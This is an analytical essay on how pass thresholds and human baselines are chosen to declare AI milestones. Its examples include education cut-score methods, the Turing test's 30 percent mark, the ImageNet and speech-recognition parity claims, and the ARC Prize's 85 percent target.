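# Who sets the pass thresholds that turn AI capability tests into declared milestones

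## What a pass threshold is and how one can be chosen

A pass threshold is the score, or the level of performance described in words, at which people say an AI model has reached a milestone. For example, if somebody decides beforehand that solving 60 of 100 programming problems counts as "human level", a company, a newspaper or a regulator can say that a model solving 62 has reached human level.

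A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it usually does, and produces a score. Somebody compares the score with a pass threshold, and somebody may then declare a milestone, which is a public statement that the system has reached the threshold. People choose the threshold and what to announce, so the same score can be compared with different thresholds and lead to different announcements.

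Many pass thresholds for AI are based on a human baseline, the measured score of a particular group of people on the same test. The most famous threshold, the Turing test's 30 percent, was not based on any measurement. AI companies set other thresholds in their safety frameworks, published policies that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold in such a policy is a level of some dangerous ability, usually described in words, at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a stranger release a pathogen, so companies use proxy tests, measurable tasks that stand in for the harm.

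Some laws use a compute threshold instead of a test. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or policy applies to a model, regardless of what the model can do. Training computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The total spent on training a model is a rough measure of computing effort. These totals are very large. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

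### Four powers

Any pass threshold involves four powers: writing the threshold, running the test, declaring the result, and rewriting the threshold later. All of them leave room for choice. The writer of the threshold decides how much is enough to pass, and whoever runs the test decides how many attempts the system gets and with what tools. In a safety framework, the declaration is called a determination, which is the decision by a named person or body that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. A company that cannot show that a model is below the threshold, which is called ruling out, may apply the safeguards as a precaution without declaring that the model has reached it.

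The power to change a threshold is easy to overlook, because it changes results without any new test. In June 1998, as Michael Kane recounts in *The Bar Examiner* (2002), the National Institutes of Health lowered its body mass index cutoff for being overweight, which added twenty-nine million Americans to the category. For an adult of 5'6", the cutoff fell from about 170 pounds to about 155. The agency had medical evidence for the change, but anyone who looked only at the count of overweight Americans would have thought that millions of people had suddenly gained weight.

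When one party holds all four powers, outsiders cannot tell whether a change in its reported results reflects a change in performance or in the threshold. American school testing is the best-documented case. Under the federal No Child Left Behind Act, states developed their own tests, set their own standards for a "proficient" pupil, and had to show progress toward proficiency, according to NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011). NCES, the federal education statistics agency, could check the states' standards because it also has results from NAEP, a national test the states do not control. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) converted each state's threshold to the national scale. It found that differences in thresholds accounted for about 70 percent of the variation between states in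 the share of proficient pupils. In fourth-grade reading, 31 states set their threshold for "proficient" below even NAEP's threshold for "basic".

States also changed their thresholds. Education Week (2009) counted at least 26 instances between 2005 and 2007 in which states had made a standard less rigorous, and 12 in which they had made one stricter. This doesn't prove a motive, and one would expect fewer than 12 increases if states were simply cheating. But one would still expect states to lower standards more often than they raised them when those standards were used to judge their own results.

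Dividing the power to set thresholds between two bodies may not be enough. In Oklahoma, the Education Department develops the cut scores (the usual name in education for numerical pass thresholds) and a separate commission approves them. Martinez-Keel (2025), in *Oklahoma board raises rigor to restore 'truth and transparency' to student testing*, describes what happened in 2024. The department convened committees of teachers and gave them benchmark scores as guides, which pointed toward lower expectations. The commission approved the result. A testing expert it hired afterwards told the commissioners that they had probably had less than half the information they needed. According to the Kansas Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter standards, third-grade reading proficiency rose from 29 to 51 percent. The department did not announce that the cut scores had changed until journalists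 found out. In May 2025 the commission voted unanimously to restore the old cut scores, and third-grade English proficiency came in at 27 percent, although the pupils, as Palmer (2025) put it, "didn't learn less".

### The Angoff method

Examiners have long had to choose pass marks and have developed procedures for doing so. Most begin by separating the performance standard, which describes what a person must be able to do to pass, from the passing score, which is the point on the scale that represents that standard. Either can be faulty on its own. A panel can have a clear idea of what makes a nurse competent but a poor idea of how many questions such a nurse would get right, or it can set a precise score without a clear idea of what competence means.

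The most widely used way of getting from description to number carries the name of William Angoff, who described it in 1971 (he credited a colleague, Ledyard Tucker). Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, set out a version that a school district could follow:

1. Choose the judges, usually 10 to 15 people who know both the subject and the kind of person who will take the test.
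2. Agree on the borderline test taker, the weakest person who still deserves to pass.
3. For each question, have each judge estimate the probability that this person would answer correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 borderline people and say how many would get it right.
4. Compare the estimates. Where they lie more than about ten percentage points apart, a judge with a high figure and a judge with a low one explain themselves, and anyone may revise.
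5. Add up each judge's probabilities, which gives the score that this judge expects from the borderline person, and average across the judges.

Between rounds, organizers often show the judges how real test takers did on each question. Some specialists object that this introduces comparisons with other people, which the method should avoid. Zieky and Perie answer that ideas about what people should do always depend on what they can do; for example, nobody demands a three-minute mile in physical education.

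Cizek's training module *Setting Passing Scores* (1996) works through an example with 13 judges and 10 questions. Here are three of those judges' second-round estimates, in percent, and the average for the whole panel.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 10 | Judge 13 | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 72.3 |
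| 5 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 72.3 |
| 6 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 70.0 |
| 7 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 71.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 66.9 |
| **Average** | **78.0** | **63.0** | **79.0** | **73.8** |

The panel expects a borderline person to get 73.8 percent, or about 7.4 questions out of 10. Nobody can score 7.4, so the recommended cut score is 8. Rounding alone raises the threshold from about 74 percent to 80. If Judge 10 had been the only judge, 7 correct answers would have been enough.

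The judges' averages moved closer together between rounds, with the standard deviation falling from 6.90 to 4.65. Cizek cautions that this agreement may mean that the judges learned from each other, or that one of them dominated the discussion.

Even then, the judges' estimate of what a borderline person would score is only a recommendation. The body with legal authority over the exam is responsible for the threshold and may adopt, adjust or reject the number. In Zieky and Perie's version, the judges' figure stays "provisional" until policymakers have weighed its consequences.

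The method's weak point is that judges must imagine a borderline test-taker. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education, on the use of a modified Angoff method for the national school tests, called the procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to form and keep a picture of the borderline pupil. Cizek thought this criticism had received little empirical study and expected the method to survive. But if experienced teachers struggle to picture a borderline fourth-grader, a panel for an AI test would find it harder to picture the weakest system that still deserves the label, because its members would have no comparable experience to draw on.

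### Whether every cut score is arbitrary

Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, criticized all such procedures in *Standards and Criteria*, a 1976 monograph whose journal version appeared in 1978. He concluded that every known attempt to derive a cut score is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises".

Glass was struck by how casually specialists picked their numbers. One asked for two-thirds correct because he was a "liberal guy", another for 90 percent out of respect for excellence, and neither had looked at how hard the questions would be. A mark of "8 out of 10" means almost nothing if it is chosen before anyone writes the questions, because questions that test the same skill can differ enormously in difficulty. On a reading test for second-graders, 88 percent could pick out the printed word "girl" when they heard it, but only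 56 percent could pick out "firm", although both questions tested the same vowel sound.

Glass also criticized careful methods, citing an experiment by Andrews and Hecht in which eight judges set a pass mark twice for the same 180-question professional exam. In Robert Ebel's method, judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate the success rate in each group. In Leo Nedelsky's, they cross out the wrong answers that a borderline person would recognize as wrong and assume a blind guess among the rest. The judges arrived at a pass mark of 69 percent by Ebel's method and 46 percent by Nedelsky's. Using rough assumptions about how the scores were distributed, Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would pass under Ebel's method and 63 percent under Nedelsky's.

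Some of that gap arises because Nedelsky's method allows no probability between one half and 1. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), notes that studies had consistently found it more lenient than other methods based on inspecting the questions. The experiment is therefore partly evidence against Nedelsky's method in particular. But someone still has to choose a method, and in this experiment that choice affected who passed more than the judges' knowledge of the profession did.

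Glass's deeper objection was that "minimal competence" does not exist. Skill runs in a continuum from none to superb, and whatever typing speed one sets as the minimum for a secretary, someone can find an employed secretary who types more slowly. Toxicologists once looked for the "minimal lethal dose" of each poison, but they gave up the idea when they realized that no single dose separated the animals that lived from those that died.

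The best-known reply to Glass came from James Popham, who argued, as Shepard reports, that standard setting is a matter of judgment but need not be capricious. A decision can be called arbitrary because nothing in nature dictates it, or because nobody thought about it. Glass had shown that standards are arbitrary in the first sense, but wrote as though the second followed. Nothing in nature dictates a two-year sentence for a thief, yet the judge who imposes it can have reasons that others may examine and challenge on appeal. Cizek's definition of standard setting is consistent with this view. It borrows from the legal idea of due process and does not refer to a true cut score to be found.

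Popham's reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that no expert can certify a line as correct, since there is no correct line to discover. People can only inspect the procedure, including who sat on the panel, what they saw, and who could overrule them. Shepard did not think Glass had been refuted. However careful the panel is, people just above and just below the line are almost indistinguishable, and the words "pass" and "fail" hide that. Popham and others also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard thought this depends on whether someone has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway. A licensing board does, because it must license a candidate or refuse, but someone who wants to know whether a school is improving can watch the scores without setting a pass mark.

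Glass's own proposal, which was of that kind, was to give up absolute levels and judge only whether performance rises or falls. He admitted that somebody would still have to decide how large a fall calls for action.

Kane's approach to the dispute is the most useful, because he asks which lines are easier to defend than others. A lifeguard must be able to swim out and come back with a struggling person. People may disagree about the distance, but the purpose of the test keeps the disagreement small. If a job regularly involves lifting 50 pounds, a 50-pound lifting test needs little defense. Courts threw out height and weight minimums for police officers and firefighters because employers could not show that they were related to the work. For high school graduation, Kane concedes nearly everything to Glass, because pupils go on to such different lives that no fact about the world determines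 how much algebra is enough. By this reasoning, a line is defensible when it is based on a specific task and a specific harm from failing at it. A "human level" threshold looks a lot like high school graduation in this respect. A threshold based on a described danger could in principle be more like the lifeguard test, if anyone can say precisely what the danger is.

### False passes, false fails and chance

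Any pass threshold produces both false passes, where a test taker passes but should have failed, and false fails, where one fails but should have passed. Raising the threshold reduces false passes but adds false fails, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a better test.

Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on what happens after the test. Zieky and Perie give the example of an airline pilot's test, where a false pass can kill people and a false fail ends somebody's career. In schools, it is less clear which error is worse. When Illinois proposed new cut scores in 2025, an official quoted in Chalkbeat's *Illinois proposes lowering scores students need to be deemed proficient on state tests* (2025) argued that the old ones had produced false fails, with pupils who were ready for college being told they were not. *Right Sizing Benchmarks for Families*, published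 by the Illinois State Board of Education, projected that proficiency would rise from 41 to 53 percent in English and from 28 to 38 percent in math but fall from 53 to 45 percent in science, so the state was not simply making every test easier to pass. The state also declined to publish results under the old cut scores, so parents could not compare results under the two standards.

The trade-off between false fails and false passes can be written as a formula. Let F be the share of false fails, P the share of false passes and C the share of test takers classified correctly. Give each false fail a weight α for how bad it is, and each false pass a weight β. The best cut score minimizes (αF + βP) / C. Glass presented this formula only to show that it still requires judgment, because somebody has to choose α and β, and people with different values will choose different numbers.

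In a test for dangerous abilities, a model passes if it can do the dangerous task, so a false fail means that people treat a dangerous model as safe. A company that worries more about this error than about false passes can leave a safety margin by setting the score that triggers action below the level it believes to be dangerous. The margin produces more false passes, which lead to safeguards on models that do not need them.

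Even when everyone agrees on the threshold, chance can make a system pass when it should fail or fail when it should pass. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and a threshold of 10, because the people who wrote it wanted systems that succeed at least half the time. A system whose true success rate is 45 percent should fail. If the tasks are independent and equally hard for it, its chance of getting exactly k of them right is C(20, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 20. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 20 gives the system about a 41 percent chance of passing.

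A system with a true rate of 55 percent should pass, and it fails a quarter of the time. Moving the mark helps with one of them at the expense of the other:

| Pass mark out of 20 | 45% system passes (false pass) | 55% system fails (false fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 6% |
| 10 | 41% | 25% |
| 12 | 13% | 59% |
| 14 | 2% | 87% |

A longer test makes a lucky pass less likely. With 200 tasks and a pass mark of 100, the system that solves 45 percent of tasks passes only about 9 percent of the time. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If the developer runs the 20-task test three times, with fresh tasks each time, and reports the best result, the same system has a 79 percent chance of passing at least once. A reader told only that it passed cannot distinguish it from a system that passes nearly every time, so developers should report the number of attempts with the score.

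## Human performance as the pass mark

An Angoff panel has to imagine a borderline test taker, whereas a human baseline comes from real people. But somebody still has to choose those people and decide how hard they should try. These choices can change the "human level" score substantially, which helps explain how Microsoft could announce human-level speech recognition twice in ten months.

### How a human baseline is made

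Organizers must first choose which people to compare AI against. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because people usually develop real-world skills fully only in adulthood and through schooling. This sets a higher threshold than a sample of everybody would. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages and health conditions would include babies and people with cognitive decline, so AI might reach "human level" more easily.

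Other researchers want the human score to come from experts. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments. The organizers recruited a group in which 74.4 percent held doctorates, and gave people questions in their own fields. Otherwise, biologists answering chemistry questions would have lowered the "expert" score.

Pay and screening also affect the human baseline, especially when the participants are strangers working online. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, at £15 an hour. It accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 80 percent on earlier work and excluded those who failed attention checks. Careless workers usually score worse, so such screening tends to raise the baseline. Participants could use the internet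 and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so their scores do not show what people can do unaided.

Finally, someone has to decide how to combine several experts' scores into one baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, has one of the most demanding baselines. The organizers paid each of 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, had at least two experts attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the baseline. If an AI system performs at the level of the median expert, any one expert has an even chance of beating it, but the better of two independent experts will beat it 75 percent of the time, and the best of four about 94 percent of the time. A system that equals an expert under a median rule would therefore usually fall short of the expert baseline under a best-attempt rule.

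### The Turing test's 30 percent

The Turing test originally used human performance as its pass mark, with no fixed number. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. If men fooled interrogators in 40 percent of games, a machine would have to fool them in 40 percent too.

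The 30 percent comes from a different passage, eight pages later, where Turing set out his own beliefs about the future. He predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He didn't describe this score as a pass mark, and in the same paragraph he defended publishing conjectures as long as they are clearly distinguished from proved facts.

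Contest organizers later subtracted 70 from 100 and treated 30 percent as a pass mark. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, organized the best-known of these contests. In 2012, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with imperfect English, fooled judges 29 percent of the time, just below the pass mark. In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, it fooled 33 percent of the judges, and Warwick declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

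The 2014 event had 30 judges and five programs. In each five-minute session, a judge typed to a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time and then decided which was which. Each judge talked once to Goostman, one of the programs, and 10 of the 30 took it for a human. The pass mark was more than 30 percent, so Goostman would have failed if it had fooled one fewer judge. A program that fools a quarter of judges in the long run would fool 10 or more out of 30 about one time in five, and having five programs compete raised the chance that at least one would pass.

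Warwick defended the result by saying that the event involved more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier contest, that independent observers had verified it, and that the organizers had not restricted the topics of conversation. These are reasonable things to want from a test, but none of them is a reason to set the pass mark at 30 percent.

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who has written a book on the test, objected to the threshold. In his view, a machine passes only if judges can identify it no better than chance, and these judges had identified Goostman correctly almost 70 percent of the time. He also thought five minutes was far too short. One of the judges estimated that slow replies left time for only four or five exchanges with each partner. Goostman used the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned the user's words into questions and fell back on stock phrases.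 Goostman's persona also gave the judges a reason to excuse its bad answers.

Shieber was right about the threshold, and later experiments show how low it was. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests that included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, as a comparison. ELIZA usually fooled a little over a fifth of interrogators, and in one group it fooled 27 percent. A pass mark of 30 percent is therefore just above what ELIZA can achieve.

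Work by the same researchers also shows that whether a model passes depends on what it is compared with. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. In a later experiment with one conversation partner at a time, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people. The researchers called this a pass, although GPT-4 exceeded only the 50 percent expected from random guessing and not the rate for real people.

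*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) returns to the three-party game, which removes this ambiguity. Each interrogator chats with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then picks which one is human. The AI wins if the interrogator picks it over the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games played by 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific. An AI passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50 percent. The researchers also applied a stricter test by checking whether the AI won significantly more than half of its games.

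OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a persona, won 73 percent of its games. Here are the overall results under three thresholds. For each of the two 50 percent thresholds, a "yes" means the system met the threshold among both the students and the Prolific participants.

| System | Win rate | Above 30% | Not reliably below 50% | Reliably above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | yes | yes | yes |
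| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | yes | yes | no |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | yes | no | no |
| ELIZA | 23% | no | no | no |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | no | no | no |

"Not reliably below 50 percent" is much closer to Turing's question than Warwick's rule is, but it is easier to pass when researchers run fewer games. Among the Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 without the persona won only 32 of 76 games, or 42 percent, and still counted as indistinguishable from a human. At the same percentage over 760 games, it would have failed. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check that the experiment could detect a weak program. This problem does not affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which won well over 50 percent of its games in both groups.

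The persona deserves some suspicion. The researchers chose it because it worked best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. The model had to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short messages and does not know much about the world, which is a bit like Goostman's excuse. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't explain everything, because the AI has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. That seems right to me for the narrow claim that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat with a stranger, which Goostman mostly could not do.

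This is not necessarily a milestone in intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness. They also suggest trying longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for guessing correctly, any of which could lower the 73 percent.

### The 5.1 percent human error rate on ImageNet

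ImageNet is a huge collection of labeled photographs, and from 2010 its organizers ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 5.1 percent on this task.

The 5.1 percent human error rate comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account of the contest, attributes it to an unnamed "annotator A1", who practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 test images. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, built the labeling website. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, he describes labeling 1,500 images himself and getting 5.1 percent wrong, against 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet, Google's winning program that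 year. The sample size and both error rates match those reported for A1. At the average pace of about one image a minute, the test images alone would have taken him about 25 hours. His labeling page credited the result to "our best annotators", although it came from only one.

A second annotator, A2, practiced on only 100 images, then labeled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong. Nearly half of A2's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. If the organizers had used A2 as the human benchmark, GoogLeNet would have been far beyond human level in 2014.

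A much harder threshold was also possible. Both annotators labeled the same 204 images, and both were wrong on only 5 of them. Counting an image as correct if either person got it right gives a human error rate of 2.4 percent, against 4.9 percent for GoogLeNet. So the same small experiment supports a "human" error rate of 12.0 percent for a lightly trained person, 5.1 percent for a well-trained person or 2.4 percent for an idealized team of two.

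In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, reported an error rate of 4.94 percent, which its subtitle described as "surpassing human-level performance". The human level was Karpathy's error rate of 5.1 percent on 1,500 images, 0.16 percentage points higher. With that many images, the 95 percent margin of error on his score is about 1.1 points either way, so his long-run error rate could easily have been 4.5 or 5.5 percent. Even if one accepts Karpathy as the representative of humanity, the data could not show whether he or the model was better.

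The answer key also contained errors. The organizers found only about 5 wrong labels among the 1,500 images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made a far more thorough check in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were incorrect and that a third of the images fitted more than one label. The validation set is not the contest's test set, and allowing five guesses reduces the effect of some ambiguous labels. Still, corrections can favor some systems over others. When Volkov and colleagues scored models' first guesses against the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 percent for conventionally trained image classifiers but by 5 to 6 percent for models that handle both text and images. Changes of that size make a comparison decided by a fraction of a point unreliable.

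None of this casts doubt on the progress. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014, and 4.94 percent was a large improvement on that. These comparisons are between programs on very similar tests, so they do not need a human baseline. The headline was wrong to suggest that programs now saw as well as people, because they were better at only part of the task. Karpathy's most common errors involved telling apart similar animals, in a contest with more than 120 breeds of dog. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in somebody's hand, which Karpathy never missed.

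### Human parity in speech recognition

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words in a transcript divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The standard test in the 2010s used recorded telephone calls from two collections. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

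For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4 percent for transcribing conversational speech. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced this number to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. Their group at Microsoft therefore measured the rate itself and described the method in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). The group included the test recordings in a batch that a commercial firm was already transcribing for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript. The error rates were 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome.

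In October 2016, Microsoft announced in *Historic Achievement* that its system had a word error rate of 5.9 percent on Switchboard. "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist. A revised version of the paper reported error rates of 5.8 percent on Switchboard and 11.0 percent on CallHome, both slightly lower than the transcribers' rates.

IBM, a competitor, thought 5.9 percent looked high and ran its own measurement. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues chose three transcribers for their past work, taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts, and had a fourth, senior transcriber check everything. The transcribers knew about the experiment. The researchers used the error rates of the most accurate of the three as the human level, 5.1 percent on Switchboard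 and 6.8 percent on CallHome. This table compares the possible baselines with the machines' results; the averages are calculated from IBM's individual scores.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | | |
| Microsoft's transcription firm | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM, average of three before checking | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM, average of three after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM, best of three after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
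| **Machines** | | |
| Microsoft, 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft, August 2017 | 5.1% | not reported |

IBM's system would have reached parity on Switchboard if IBM had used the transcribers' average error rate before their work was checked, and it beat one of the three transcribers even after checking. IBM had an obvious interest in undermining a rival's claim, but the threshold it chose also kept it from claiming parity itself. IBM (2017) announced only that its technology was "ever closer to human parity", and Neowin's *IBM beats Microsoft's word error rate in speech recognition, achieves 5.5%* quoted the company as saying that it was "not popping the champagne yet".

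In August 2017 Microsoft accepted IBM's stricter figure of 5.1 percent as the human error rate and announced that its new system had reached it. That result covered only the easier half of the test. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) concedes that human performance is a range that depends on effort, and it leaves the harder half, CallHome, for future work. IBM's measurement had shown the wider gap between machine and human on CallHome, where Microsoft's 2016 system had an error rate of 11.0 percent, against 6.8 percent for IBM's best transcriber.

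I don't think either company's human baseline was simply wrong. Microsoft measured ordinary professional work, which is the right comparison for a business deciding whether to replace its transcription firm. IBM measured what good transcribers can do when they take great care. Stolcke and Droppo asked where to "draw the line on human effort", since IBM could have added more transcribers or let them confer. An earlier study of similar calls found that careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of words, and quick ones on 9.6 percent. If quick transcription had been the baseline, machines would have reached parity before Microsoft's announcement.

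Transcription error is also hard to measure exactly, because people made the reference transcripts too. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that conversational speech has no objective correct version apart from human transcription. Part of the measured "error" is therefore disagreement between listeners about, for example, a mumbled word.

Saon and colleagues raised a different worry, that the machines might have learned the test speakers' voices, because 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked this and found that their system did worse on the four new speakers, with an average error rate of 7.5 percent against 5.9 percent for the others, but so did the human transcribers, at 7.7 against 6.0 percent. The new speakers were probably just harder to understand, though four is a small sample.

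Error rates on Switchboard had been stuck at around 15 percent in the mid-2000s but fell to 5.1 percent by 2017. When Stolcke and Droppo showed conference visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, the visitors picked out the human one only 53 percent of the time. *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, called the first result "an important and impressive milestone" while noting that harder tasks remained. But Microsoft overstated the result when it announced that its technology recognized the words in a conversation "as well as a person does", because it had tested only two kinds of telephone call. Its 2017 announcement listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech, which people deal with every day, as unsolved.

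### Human baselines in recent AI evaluations

One might expect researchers to have become more careful after these episodes. Some have, as the preparation for TasteVal shows, but an audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) suggests that many have not. It covered 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 of them reported a human baseline, and 47 of these gave a score. Just one stated how long the people had to answer, and just one gave the resolution of their screens. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether a model beat people who studied each picture for five minutes or people who glanced at it. (The human scores for the ARC-AGI puzzles, which come with prize money, raise similar questions.)

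Reporting standards could fix part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. For human baselines, it asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they compare the model with anything other than the average human score, such as the best score, they should explain why. A developer that uses no human baseline should explain why and describe what it used instead.

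A company that wants to announce a breakthrough benefits from a weak human baseline. In tests of dangerous abilities, however, a company that would rather not find its model dangerous benefits from a strong one, because the model is then less likely to match the experts. Readers need details about the baseline in both cases. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist and found noticeable gaps in them. It suggested that companies could close many of these gaps by copying one another's best practices.

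Even with better reporting, a human baseline still treats one group of people as representative of all humanity. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes using human data to fix a scale for each ability, then placing AI systems and different groups of people on it. Karpathy, annotator A2 and GoogLeNet would each have a position on such a scale, and anyone calling one of those positions "human level" would have to say whose level it was.

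## Milestones defined by prizes, contracts and reporting conventions

Some of the best-known pass thresholds in AI come from people who needed a number for a practical purpose. Contest organizers need a score at which to award the prize, parties to a contract need an event that ends someone's obligations, and researchers who want one figure per model have to pick a success rate. Companies and journalists then quote the number as a fact about how capable AI has become.

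### The ARC Prize's 85 percent

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of colored grids. One unstated rule, such as moving all the shapes to the bottom, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result with every cell correct. The puzzles require counting, symmetry and a basic sense of objects, but no language or factual knowledge.

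In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize and renamed the test ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do whatever a person can. They offered $500,000 for a program that scored at least 85 percent on 100 secret puzzles within 12 hours and without internet access.

At the launch, the organizers described the 85 percent target as the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles. About a day later, ARC Prize (2024) admitted that researchers had tested people only on the training puzzles, which are easier. The organizers had considered targets as high as 95 to 100 percent and called their choice "somewhat arbitrary". They settled on 85 because of the published studies, and because it was high enough to count the test as solved but allowed for some faulty puzzles. A commentary, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million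 Reasoning Challenge*, connected the number with the 84 percent that people had scored in a New York University study, which used only 40 puzzles.

Three months later, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) provided better human data. It tested 1,729 people recruited online across all 800 public puzzles. With three attempts at each puzzle, they averaged 76.2 percent on the training puzzles and 64.2 percent on the evaluation puzzles. With the two attempts that the contest's rules allow, they averaged 60.2 percent on the evaluation puzzles, about 25 points below the prize threshold. The two people who had first checked the secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, well above the threshold.

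These differences began to matter in December 2024, when the organizers tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 100 unpublished puzzles. In one configuration o3 produced 6 candidate solutions per puzzle and scored 75.7 percent. In the other it produced 1,024, used about 172 times as much computation, and scored 87.5 percent. Whether o3 "passed" depends on the configuration and on the threshold:

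| Possible threshold | o3, 75.7% | o3, 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60.2%: online workers, evaluation puzzles, two attempts | pass | pass |
| 76.2%: online workers, training puzzles, three attempts | fail | pass |
| 85%: ARC Prize target | fail | pass |
| 97%: lower of the two original testers | fail | fail |

The people and the model did not all get the same puzzles, but o3 was also tested on the 400 public evaluation puzzles that LeGris and colleagues had used. It scored 82.8 and 91.5 percent on those, compared with a human average of 64.2 percent.

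In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and thought the model was arguably approaching human level on the ARC-AGI puzzles. He also wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI", since o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He set no numerical threshold for AGI, but would accept that it had arrived when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

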